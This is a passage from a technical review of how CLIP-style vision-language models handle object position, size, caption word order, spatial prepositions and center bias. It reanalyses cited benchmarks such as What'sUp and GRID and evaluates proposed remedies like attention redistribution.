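The pictures also differ in how unusual they are. SI-Score shows a whole object, though often in an implausible scene. In the test with strips, a flat color covers six sevenths of the image, and the visible part may contain only a dog's legs or a row of windows. A strip at the top or bottom has one border with the flat color, while any other strip has two. The second border might lower CLIP's accuracy, making the first and last positions look better than they are. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was tested on pictures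 with the same borders and showed no such pattern, so this explanation works only if CLIP is more sensitive to them.

SI-Score's images resemble ordinary photographs more closely than the strip test's do, but we learn less about the model from its relative scores. The strip test is better evidence that position alone can affect CLIP's embedding, but weaker evidence of how often this leads to a wrong label.

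*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) uses more natural pictures to test whether an object's position affects programs that score how well a text fits an image. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right of the same scene raised the scores by about 7% to 9%, although human judges had no majority preference between the two versions in 96.6% of cases. Blurring the original picture changed the scores much less than moving the object did, so a loss of image quality is unlikely to be the main cause.

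A change of that size in a similarity score does not necessarily change the label. In the earlier example, a photograph had a similarity of 0.28 with "boxer" and 0.25 with "bulldog", and CLIP was about 95% confident in "boxer". If moving the dog lowered both similarities by 8%, the confidence would still be 94%. If it lowered only the similarity with "boxer", the confidence would fall to 68%. Position therefore affects classification most when it changes the similarity with one class more than the similarity with its closest competitor.

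## Images with several objects and captions that state their positions

A photograph of a kitchen may show a mug, a bowl and a kettle, but a contrastive model still reduces it to one embedding, so the objects compete for influence on that vector. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose each object has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the image embedding is a weighted sum of these directions, scaled to length 1. If the mug has weight a and the bowl has weight b, the similarities with their names are:

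$$\text{mug: }\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}},\qquad \text{bowl: }\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

If an image's embedding were a weighted sum of perpendicular object vectors, an image of a mug alone would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the mug vector. Adding a bowl of equal weight would lower this to 0.71, although the mug hasn't changed. If the mug had three times the bowl's weight, the similarities would be 0.95 with the mug vector and 0.32 with the bowl vector. The sum would also be the same whether the mug was to the left or the right of the bowl, so the embedding wouldn't record their arrangement. Real embeddings aren't simple sums, but CLIP has both weaknesses to some degree.

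Benchmarks with one label per image don't show whether a model overlooks some objects or favors large ones. If the label is "dog", a model can ignore the ball next to the dog without lowering its score. The labeled object is usually the main subject, so a preference for large objects may even raise the score.

### Large objects and first-mentioned objects

*CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes made with 3D software, which let the team control the number, size and position of the objects. Their ComCO dataset has about 190,000 images of 72 everyday objects, and SimCO has about 85,000 images of 17 simple shapes, such as cubes and stars. Each image shows two to five objects, and its caption lists them, joined by "and". For the image tests, the team made one object larger than the rest and varied its position.

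The retrieval test compared the embedding of each scene with embeddings of single-object pictures and recorded which object was closest. The same test for the text encoder compared each caption with the names of single objects. The table shows the results for four objects in ComCO. If all objects had equal influence, every figure would be 25%.

| Model | Scenes: large object closest | Captions: first object closest |
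|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 65% | 50% |
| CLIP, LAION | 85% | 64% |
| CLIP, DataComp | 85% | 71% |
| CLIP with XLM-RoBERTa text encoder | 87% | 44% |
| SigLIP | 78% | 58% |

The preferences are clear in every model, but the exact figures for scenes are unreliable. They add up to 100% across the four objects, so they apparently leave out scenes whose closest match was an object that wasn't there. Few scenes may have remained, since the four shares for OpenAI's model (65.22%, 17.39%, 8.70% and 8.70%) match 15, 4, 2 and 2 out of 23. A more detailed table by Abbasi and colleagues gives different figures for the same test, with 68% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 85% for its ViT-B/32.

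The classification test avoids this problem. Abbasi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a particular object from the embedding of the whole scene. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two objects, the classifiers identified the large object correctly in 99.8% of scenes and the small one in 41.3%. Competition between the objects may not explain the whole difference, because a small object also shows less detail. Testing the same small object alone would separate the two causes.

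For captions with four objects, the classifiers recovered the first object 87% of the time, each of the two middle objects about 31%, and the last 74%. In the retrieval test, this model's text encoder matched the last object only 9% of the time. Its embedding therefore contains much information about the last object that has little effect on similarity.

The preference for the first object also depends on the form of the caption. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that it persists when descriptive phrases separate the objects. But with longer captions for four SimCO shapes, the first shape accounted for only 16% of the successful retrievals by OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and the second for 33%. The preference for large objects was weaker in COCO photographs than in the rendered scenes. For OpenAI's model, the largest of four objects was the closest match 43% of the time and the smallest 11%.

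Even so, both preferences can affect which caption a model chooses. Abbasi and colleagues had models choose between a correct caption and one that named an absent object. When the large object came first in the correct caption and the absent object came first in the wrong one, OpenAI's model chose correctly for 99.6% of ComCO scenes. When both objects came last, its accuracy was 52.2%, about the same as guessing. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 72.4%.

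Embedding each object's name separately and combining the results raised the lower scores to 88.6% for OpenAI's model and 99.1% for SigLIP. This works for captions that only list objects, but it would not help with "a mug to the left of a bowl", since splitting the caption removes the objects' relative position.

### Where the preferences come from

The image encoder's bias toward large objects probably comes from pooling, since a larger object contributes more patches to the [CLS] token. Abbasi and colleagues measured the attention weights in 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects, and the large object received the most attention in total. They report the same bias in vision transformers other than CLIP.

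They propose that the image encoder's preference for large objects leads the text encoder to favor the first words of a caption during training. If people tend to mention the largest object first, and the image embedding mostly describes that object, the text encoder can match that embedding by giving the first words more weight.

To support this, they took a random sample of 200,000 LAION image-caption pairs, used a language model to extract the objects from each caption, and measured those objects in the image with a segmentation model. The largest object usually came early in the caption, as it did in COCO. They also tested a CLIP model after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion training samples, and the share of captions it matched to their first object rose steadily. Two text encoders trained without images, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, most often matched captions listing four objects to the last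 one, so the preference for the first object isn't common to all text encoders.

These findings fit the explanation but don't establish it. People may name the main subject first, whatever its size, and a text encoder could learn that order independently of the image encoder's preference. The rise during training would look the same in both cases. Shuffling the training captions is a more direct test. In Wu and Albreiki's experiment, this weakened the preference but didn't eliminate it, so caption order is probably only part of the cause.

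### The What'sUp photographs

A model that recognizes every object in a scene may still not recognize how they are arranged. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested this in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* with 820 photographs they took themselves. The What'sUp photographs come in 205 sets of four, each showing the same two objects in different arrangements. In subset A, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In subset B, two household objects stand on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other. They used a tripod to keep almost everything else the same. Other researchers later used these controlled photographs to measure center bias.

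For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Random guessing scores 25%, and so does always choosing the most likely arrangement, such as a mug on a table, because every set of photographs also includes the unlikely arrangements. Kamath and colleagues also score pairs of photographs with opposite prepositions, where the model must choose the correct caption for both. The table shows five of the 18 models they tested.

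| Model | Photographs correct | Pairs correct, subset A |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1% | 1.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 0.5% |
| NegCLIP | 34.4% | 5.3% |
| XVLM 16M | 41.9% | 31.1% |
| BLIP-VQA | 47.8% | 44.2% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% |

People with graduate training in language processing answered all 100 sampled examples correctly. NegCLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned on captions with scrambled word order. The two best models in the table aren't purely contrastive. XVLM processes image and text together and was trained with boxes drawn around objects, and BLIP-VQA was trained to answer questions about pictures.

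CLIP scores below chance on pairs of photographs because it tends to prefer the same preposition for every photograph. *CompoSET* (2026) tested ViT-B/32 with only two captions to choose from, the correct one and its opposite. The model was right for 90.7% of the "left of" photographs and 11.2% of the "right of" photographs, an average of 51%, but it got both photographs right in only 4.9% of pairs.

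When the model instead had to choose between two photographs for one caption, a preference for certain captions couldn't affect the result. It scored 49.8% for "left of" and 51.7% for "right of", close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its preference for certain captions therefore doesn't hide an ability to tell left from right.

Kamath and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by subtracting each caption's average similarity with a large set of other images. The subtraction raised ViT-B/32's pair score in subset A from 0.5% to 8.7%, slightly above chance, but its accuracy on single photographs stayed at about 30%.

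### Whether rare prepositions explain the failure

Kamath and colleagues looked for the cause in LAION-2B, the training set of several CLIP models. After they removed non-spatial uses such as "under $25", only about 0.22% of captions contained any of the spatial phrases they studied. "To the left of" and "to the right of" each appeared in about 0.0005%, or roughly 10,000 of 2 billion captions. Many of the phrases are also ambiguous. For example, "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture.

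The contrastive loss does little to teach a model these phrases, even when they appear in captions. A batch of 32,768 pairs may contain several breeds of dog, so learning breeds helps the model match images to captions. The same batch is unlikely to contain both "a dog on a table" and "a dog under a table", so the model can find the right caption without using the preposition.

In one experiment, describing position with a more common word seemed to help; "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions. Two LAION-trained CLIP models averaged 52% when choosing between captions such as "a bowl behind a mug" and "a mug behind a bowl". They averaged 67% with captions such as "a mug with a bowl in the background".

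But the new wording also reversed the order of the objects, so the correct caption now named the object in front first. Objects closer to the camera also look larger, so CLIP's biases toward large and first-mentioned objects could account for some or all of the gain. Comparing "behind" with "a mug in front of a bowl" would help separate the effect of word order from that of the word "background".

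More training on prepositions hasn't solved the problem. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on 4 million LAION pairs with spatial prepositions, which raised its What'sUp score only from 31.0% to 33.1%. When they added wrong captions with the opposite preposition, the score fell to 29.3%, because the model learned to narrow the choice to the correct caption and its opposite but not to choose between them. Training on spatial captions for COCO and similar photographs raised accuracy on new photographs of that kind by about 15 points but lowered the What'sUp score to 26.7%.

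Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested the effect of the rarity of spatial relations in captions by training 24 small CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images. In some training sets, every caption stated a true spatial relation. The models still averaged 50.0% on What'sUp's left and right photographs, the same as guessing, and accuracy did not improve with more relational captions. The text embeddings of "left" and "right" remained almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 even when every caption stated a relation.

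Rarity is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although each of these models processed only 29 million samples, far fewer than large CLIP models do. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also cite work by Hoehing and colleagues in which fine-tuning on pictures with swapped objects raised left-right accuracy on a different test from 49% to 56–57%, so suitable training may help a little.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

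Fine-tuned versions of CLIP have made little progress on the original task. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) compares six models fine-tuned to handle relations and word order better. They scored between 28.5% and 34.4%, compared with 30.7% for ordinary CLIP. The best was still NegCLIP, which was also in the 2023 study.

Newer encoders haven't improved at matching left and right either. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten, including three SigLIP 2 models and CLIP models trained on DataComp and DFN data. Given a caption, each model had to choose between two photographs of the same objects. Average accuracy was 50.2%.

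Some newer encoders retain positions better internally. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports estimates of each object's position in the subset A photographs. Out of roughly 400 photographs, the estimates contradicted the true relation in 147 with CLIP ViT-B/16 and in 36 with a SigLIP 2 model.

Models that generate text have largely solved this task. According to *Lost in Space?* (2026), GPT-5 and Alibaba's larger Qwen models score close to the maximum on What'sUp. The difficulty therefore comes from how contrastive models represent or compare images and texts, not from photographs that are unusually hard to interpret.

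### Missing from the embedding or not matched to the text

A model may match an image with the wrong caption because the image embedding lacks the necessary information, or because it contains the information in a form that the text embedding doesn't match. If the information is missing, the image encoder may need to be retrained or replaced. A mismatch could take much less work to correct.

Kamath and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether image embeddings represent how objects are arranged. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If the change from "under" to "on" were the same for all objects, the result would be closest to that of a bowl on the table. This happened in only 9% of cases, compared with 61% in a similar test with colors.

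The low score doesn't show that the information is missing. The calculation adds the embedding of the bowl under the table, which is a wrong answer, and the result stays close to it if the two mug photographs have similar embeddings. This probably explains why the score is below the 25% expected from guessing.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found strong evidence of a mismatch for colors. They tested whether CLIP matched rendered scenes, such as a red cube with a blue sphere, to the correct caption or to one with the colors swapped. Accuracy was between 50% and 56% on three sets of scenes. The model behaved as if each caption were a "bag of words", in which it doesn't matter which color belongs to which object.

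They then trained linear classifiers to name the color of a particular object from the image embedding alone or the text embedding alone. The test used combinations of colors and objects that did not appear in training. With simple shapes and eight colors, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and nearly always for text.

A classifier given only the two colors in a scene, and not which object had which, would be right about 56% of the time, so that is a better baseline than the 12% from guessing one of eight colors. To test this in practice, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to recognize which colors were present. Classifiers on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP did clearly better, so its embeddings do contain information about which color belongs to which object. In image embeddings, this information becomes less reliable as scenes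 get more crowded, with accuracy falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

Their method LABCLIP makes this information usable without changing either encoder. It multiplies each text embedding y by a matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding x:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=x\cdot(Ay)$$

Training adjusts only A, using captions with swapped colors as wrong answers. For the simple shapes, accuracy on new combinations rose from 58% to 95%. The image embeddings did not change, so they must already have contained the information about which color belonged to which shape. LABCLIP also improved on real photographs, although it was slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects.

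Koishigarina and colleagues don't claim that this result extends to positions. LABCLIP was no better than CLIP on a spatial test unless they trained it with spatial data. Colors may be easier than positions because the patches that show a cube also show its color, whereas left and right depend on how distant patches relate to each other.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested positions directly and found evidence for both causes. They used the fact that mirroring a picture swaps left and right. If z(I) is the embedding of picture I, and FI is its mirror image, they take half the difference:

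$$z^-(I)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

What the two embeddings share cancels out, leaving only the part that changes under mirroring. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish left from right using this part were compared with CLIP's own caption matching. Another test used two cut-out objects on a plain background, arranged in four directions. The last column gives the accuracy of a method that uses the patch tokens.

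| Pictures | Guessing | Caption matching | Classifier on image embedding | Patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, left or right | 50% | 47–51% | 77–99% | 89–99% |
| Cut-outs, four directions | 25% | 25–31% | 48–51% | 81–99% |

On What'sUp, the image embeddings contain information about the objects' positions, but the caption embeddings don't match it. For every encoder, the difference between the "left" and "right" text embeddings was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the image embeddings differed. Rephrasing the captions didn't help. A search of a million captions per encoder yielded a pair that worked for only one of the ten encoders, a convolutional CLIP model, and that pair was right only about 68% of the time.

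On the cut-outs, by contrast, the classifiers almost always identified whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but not which object was where. They scored 50%, as expected from knowing the axis and guessing the order. More complex classifiers didn't do much better. The patch tokens still contained the order, so pooling lost it for these pictures.

This may be because one object stays in place in What'sUp while the other moves, so a classifier may only need to detect which side of the picture is occupied. In the cut-out pictures, the same two places are always occupied, so the classifier has to identify which object is in which place. The What'sUp result is therefore weaker evidence that the embedding contains the relation between the objects. On photographs of cluttered scenes, classifiers using the image embedding also scored close to chance, while those using the patch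 tokens reached 72–75% accuracy on a selection of common object pairs.

To use the patch tokens, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou estimate how far to the left or right each object is. They convert every patch token into a vector p_j that can be compared with text, and give each of the N patches a horizontal coordinate x_j from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. For an object's name with text embedding t, they compute:

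$$m(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,(p_j\cdot t)$$

If an image has three patches in a row, with coordinates −1, 0 and 1, and their similarities to "mug" are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, then m for "mug" is about −0.033. If their similarities to "bowl" are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.28, m for "bowl" is about 0.027. The bowl's value is higher by 0.06, so the mug is probably to the left of the bowl. The method scales and weights this difference, then adds it to CLIP's usual similarity.

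The team tested the method on 118,287 COCO photographs, comparing pictures with the requested arrangement to pictures of the same kinds of objects in the opposite arrangement. Accuracy for left and right rose from 51–53% to 81–96%, without any training. But the method must be given the two objects named in the query and the relation between them. When a program had to extract these from ordinary sentences, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, because the program succeeded for only 37% of the left-right queries and the method used CLIP's usual matching for the rest.

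## Recognition of objects away from the center

A model may recognize a mug even if it can't identify whether the mug is to the left or right of a table. In April 2026, Chew and colleagues tested whether CLIP models recognize objects equally well everywhere in a picture. They call lower accuracy on objects away from the center "center bias."

### Naming both objects in a photograph

Their first test uses subset A of the What'sUp photographs, which show a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The 105 photographs with the object on the furniture form the center group, because the object is then usually near the middle of the picture. The other 313 form the off-center group. (The total of 418 is slightly higher than the 408 photographs that Kamath and colleagues count in subset A.)

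The model only has to identify the objects in the image, not choose a preposition. For an image of a pot and a chair, the four possible answers are the pot alone, the chair alone, both objects, and a wrong answer with as many tokens as the correct one. Only the answer that names both objects is correct, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Center bias is accuracy on the center group minus accuracy on the off-center group.

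All 17 models did worse on the off-center group. The table shows six of them, including EVA-02, another family of CLIP-style encoders.

| Model | Center | Off-center | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 17.5 points |
| SigLIP at 512 pixels | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 points |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 31.0 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 41.6 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 55.2 points |
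| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 89.5% | 33.5% | 56.0 points |

Average accuracy across the 17 models was 70.1% on the center group and 33.1% on the off-center group. Larger models usually did better on both groups, but the gaps between the two weren't always smaller. For EVA-02, the gap rose from 42.5 points with a ViT-B/16 to 53.5 with a ViT-L/14, and to 56.0 at the higher resolution.

A small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly wherever the object is. DetailCLIP, a version of CLIP designed to capture finer detail, had a gap of only 22.2 points, but it scored 28.6% on the center group, barely better than guessing.

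The two ViT-L/14 models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP have nearly the same design and differ mainly in their training data. Their accuracies on the off-center group differ by 31 points, so training has a large influence on the gap, whatever its cause.

### How a small change in the embedding can cause a large gap

OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 10.5% on the off-center group, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that failed to detect the small object should do no worse than chance unless it tended to pick one of the wrong answers. In an example from Chew and colleagues, CLIP correctly picks "a pot and a chair" when the pot is in the middle, but picks "a chair" when the pot is off-center.

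Choosing "a chair" doesn't mean that the embedding contains nothing about the pot. In the earlier simplified calculation with perpendicular object directions, let a be the pot's weight in the image embedding and b the chair's. If the text embedding of "a pot and a chair" gives both objects equal weight, the correct answer beats "a chair" when:

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}>\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a>(\sqrt{2}-1)\,b\approx 0.41\,b$$

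The pot therefore needs at least 41% of the chair's weight for the model to answer correctly. At 45%, the similarities are 0.93 for both objects and 0.91 for the chair alone, so the model answers correctly. At 38%, the two values are swapped and the model answers incorrectly, although the embedding contains almost as much of the pot.

If many photographs are near this threshold, a slight effect of position can change the answer on a large share of them. A large piece of furniture makes this more likely, because the models' preference for large objects can bring many photographs close to the threshold. That preference can't create the gap by itself, since the furniture is about the same size in both groups.

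Word order may matter too. In the example, the correct answer names the pot first. If the text embedding gave the first object twice the weight of the second, the pot would need 62% of the chair's weight for the model to choose the correct answer.

A simpler test would avoid the threshold by having the model choose between "a pot" and the name of an object that isn't in the picture, leaving out "a chair". High accuracy would mean that the model still recognizes the pot, even where it would otherwise label the picture "a chair".

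### Other differences between the two groups

The center and off-center photographs differ in more than the object's position. A table can hide part of an object underneath it or leave it in shadow. Only about a third of the off-center photographs show an object under a table, which limits how much of the accuracy gap these effects can explain. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 got about 33 of the 313 off-center photographs right. Even if all 33 showed the object to the left or right of the furniture, the model's accuracy on left and right photographs would be 16%, which is 50 percentage points below its accuracy on the center group.

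Among the better models, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 made 73 errors on the off-center group and SigLIP made 95. About 104 photographs in this group show the object under the furniture. All of either model's errors could be in those photographs, so the totals don't show whether the models made errors on the other off-center photographs.

The images in the center group also show the more familiar arrangement, a mug on a table. Web captions presumably mention mugs on tables much more often than mugs on the floor beside a chair. A model may therefore score the caption "a mug and a table" higher for the usual scene, wherever the mug is in the frame. Moving the camera sideways would separate the effect of position from that of familiarity, because the mug could then be near the edge while still standing on the table.

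Preprocessing could add to the gap if the central crop cuts off part of an object at the far left or right.

The paired objects in subset B of What'sUp are closer in size than those in subset A, so neither would dominate the picture as much. However, subset B has no arrangement that corresponds to subset A's center group.

### One object on a textured background

Chew and colleagues built a second test, GRID, to separate the effect of an object's position from the effects of its size and surroundings. Each image contains one small picture pasted onto a textured background. The pictures come from CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Food-101 (dishes), with ten classes from each.

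In the main version, a 7 × 7 grid divides the background. Each small picture appears twice, at the same size and on the same background, once in the central cell and once at a random place in the outer ring. The 3,000 small pictures give 6,000 images for each of three sizes. The small picture is always completely inside the frame, unlike the objects near the edge in SI-Score.

The smallest pictures are one patch wide, which for a ViT-B/32 is one cell of the grid, or about 2% of the image. The table shows the results at this size, averaged over the three sources, next to the same models' gaps on What'sUp.

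| Model | GRID, center | GRID, outer ring | GRID gap | What'sUp gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 19.1% | 15.7% | 3.4 points | 31.0 points |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 4.5 points | 17.5 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 17.2% | 15.1% | 2.1 points | 55.2 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 35.2% | 31.4% | 3.8 points | 41.6 points |

The gaps on GRID are small but probably not due to chance. With 3,000 images in each position, the standard error of a difference is about one point, and all four models do better when the object is in the center. GRID is therefore better evidence than What'sUp that position itself affects recognition.

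Low accuracy may make the effect look smaller than it is. If the models choose among ten class names, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Their average accuracy on tiny objects in the center is 25.5%, which would be 15.5 points above guessing. Moving the objects to the edge lowers average accuracy by 3.45 points, or 22% of that margin.

However, the low accuracies can't explain the whole difference between the two tests. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 has the largest gap of the four models on What'sUp and the smallest on GRID, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the smallest on What'sUp and the largest on GRID. If both tests mainly measured sensitivity to position, they should rank the models more similarly. The pattern is consistent with most of the What'sUp gap coming from the competing object, the form of the answers and the other differences between the groups, but four models are too few to establish this.

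Chew and colleagues also tested larger pictures with the two OpenCLIP models. Accuracy rose with picture size but remained higher at the center than in the outer ring. The largest pictures are five patches wide, so with a ViT-B/32 they can move only one cell from the center before reaching the edge. The remaining gap is surprising because they cover the middle of the image whether they are at the center or at the edge.

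### Why strips and small pictures give different results

GRID seems to contradict the experiment in which Wu and Albreiki moved a strip of a photograph through seven positions. In that experiment, CLIP models tended to do best when the strip was at the beginning or the end, rather than in the middle.

Both results can be right, because the strips apparently move only up and down, while GRID's outer ring also includes the left and right edges. CLIP could be weak at the sides and strong at the top and bottom. Separate accuracies for all 49 cells would show any such difference, which is lost in GRID's average over the outer ring.

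The images also differ. A strip may contain a piece of sky or floor, which has a usual place in a photograph, whereas a small picture of a shirt on a textured background has none. Wu and Albreiki found that CLIP's ViT-L/14 matched a strip to its caption better when the strip was in its original position than in most other positions, except the beginning and the end. They suggest that this model retains more information about position than CLIP's ViT-B/16, which showed little or no such effect. Sensitivity to where things usually appear could lower accuracy on a pot beside a chair without much affecting accuracy on GRID.

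### Which concepts the embedding contains

To find out why off-center objects are harder to recognize, Chew and colleagues used SpLiCE to examine what the image embedding contains. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which rewrites a CLIP embedding as a short list of words with weights.

The list draws on the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, with unsuitable captions and near-duplicates removed. CLIP's text encoder turns each concept into a vector.

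CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the shared space, so image vectors can't be built directly from text vectors. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from the image and the average concept embedding from each concept, then scale the results back to length 1. If x is the image vector and the columns of the matrix C are the concept vectors, SpLiCE looks for the weights w that solve:

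$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-x\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the weighted concepts add up to something close to the image vector. The second term penalizes every unit of weight, which reduces most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ keeps fewer concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that keep about 10 to 30. They don't allow negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

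Chew and colleagues applied this to What'sUp photographs of a dog and a table. When the dog is in the center, "table" has a weight of 0.121, "dog" 0.034 and "puppy" 0.018. When the dog is at the edge, the weight of "table" rises to 0.145, and neither "dog" nor "puppy" is among the eight highest-weighted concepts. They say the concept vanishes from the embedding, and show similar examples with other objects.

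But a concept can drop off the list without vanishing from the embedding. If all the concept vectors were at right angles to each other, the solution for each concept would be:

$$w_i=\max(0,\ c_i\cdot x-\lambda)$$

With λ = 0.20, a similarity of 0.23 gives a weight of 0.03, and a similarity of 0.19 gives a weight of zero. A drop of about a sixth in similarity therefore removes the concept from the list. Real concept vectors overlap, so the actual solution is more complicated, but it has the same kind of cutoff.

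The list also describes only part of the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues found that the rebuilt embeddings classified images almost as well as the originals but were not very similar to them, a difference they attribute to non-semantic information. Information about a small object could also be in the part that SpLiCE leaves out. Training a linear classifier to detect the dog from the whole embedding would be a stricter test of whether information about the dog has been lost.

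An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows that image embeddings can retain off-center content. To test whether embeddings combine additively, they put one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. They then found the weights that best reconstructed the combined image's embedding from the embeddings of the two separate pictures. For ImageNet pictures, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, so both off-center pictures contributed strongly.

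The experiment doesn't test whether the center has an advantage, because nothing occupied the middle of those images. It could do so with one picture in the center and an equally large one in a corner. The difference between the weights would then measure center bias without depending on the wording of any answer.

### What the attention maps show

Chew and colleagues propose that pooling causes the loss. Their attention maps show how much attention a token gives to each patch in the last layer. In one photograph, the [CLS] token attends mostly to the table in the middle, while patch tokens also attend to a bottle and an electrical socket. They conclude that the patch tokens contain information about these objects but that the [CLS] token does not capture it.

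Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's results also support the idea that pooling loses information, since they could recover the arrangement of two cut-out objects from the patch tokens but not from the image embedding. The maps are weaker evidence about objects away from the center. The table is both the largest and the most central object in this photograph, and Abbasi and colleagues found that the largest object generally receives the most attention. A map of this photograph therefore can't show whether the table attracts attention because of its size or its position.

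A token can also receive high attention but contribute little, because the vectors in the weighted sum differ in length and content. By the last layer, a token at the position of the table may already contain information about the bottle.

The loss also occurs in models without a [CLS] token. SigLIP, which has none, has a gap of 27.5 points on What'sUp. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that center bias occurs in such models and leave its cause there to future work.

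### Removing the [CLS] token's attention to itself

If pooling gives too much weight to the center, changing the weights should help. The method that Chew and colleagues call attention redistribution does this in the last layer, without any training. The [CLS] token normally gives some of its attention to itself. They set this weight to zero and scale up the weights of the N patches so that they again add up to 1:

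$$\tilde{\alpha}_{\text{cls}}=0,\qquad \tilde{\alpha}_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha_k}$$

Chew and colleagues argue that this makes the center less dominant. But it multiplies every patch weight by the same number, as these invented weights show:

| | [CLS] token | Center patches | Edge patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| After | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Center patches have three times the weight of edge patches both before and after the change, so the method doesn't correct a bias toward center patches.

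The change can still help in another way. The [CLS] token already contains what it collected in earlier layers. Suppose 5% of that content concerns the mug and 95% the table, while the mug makes up 25% of what the patches contribute. With the weights above, the change raises the mug's share of the sum from 17% (0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 25%) to 25%. This gain would not depend on the mug being off-center. The layer also adds the sum to the token's previous value, so the change doesn't remove everything the token collected earlier.

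Chew and colleagues applied the method to four models. The table shows accuracy on What'sUp before and after the change.

| Model | Center | Off-center | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% → 76.2% | 31.9% → 49.2% | 31.0 → 27.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% → 94.3% | 76.7% → 77.3% | 17.5 → 17.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% → 68.6% | 10.5% → 25.2% | 55.2 → 43.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% → 89.5% | 46.0% → 48.9% | 41.6 → 40.6 |
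| Average | 77.6% → 82.2% | 41.3% → 50.2% | 36.3 → 32.0 |

Off-center accuracy rises by an average of 8.9 points, which is useful for a change that needs no training. Center accuracy also rises, by 4.6 points, so the average gap narrows by only 4.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two small models, and OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 only reaches chance accuracy on the off-center group.

On GRID, average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 26.0% in the center and from 22.1% to 22.7% in the outer ring, so the gap stays at about 3.4 points. This is expected from a method that leaves the relative weights of center and edge patches unchanged. Its success on What'sUp suggests that the [CLS] token underuses information in the patch tokens, but does not suggest that excessive attention to the center is the reason.

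Part of the gain on What'sUp may also come from the test's format. The correct answer always names two objects, so any change that makes a model favor such answers can raise its accuracy. The wrong answer of equal length controls for a general preference for long answers, but not for a model that recognizes only the table and prefers the longer answer that mentions it. Adding photographs of a table with nothing near it, for which "a table" would be correct, would reveal a shift toward answers that name two objects.

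A stronger test of the explanation would increase the weight of edge patches relative to center patches while leaving the [CLS] token's weight unchanged. Chew and colleagues report that a seemingly simpler method, replacing the [CLS] token with the average of all patch tokens, doesn't work, because CLIP's final projection was trained only on the [CLS] token.

### Drawing red boxes around objects

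The second remedy changes the picture instead of the model. Chew and colleagues use GroundingDINO, a separate object detector, to find the objects in a picture, and draw red boxes around them before CLIP processes it. They build on a finding by Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) that a red circle drawn on an image directs CLIP's attention to what is inside it. The method works with any contrastive model, including those without a [CLS] token.

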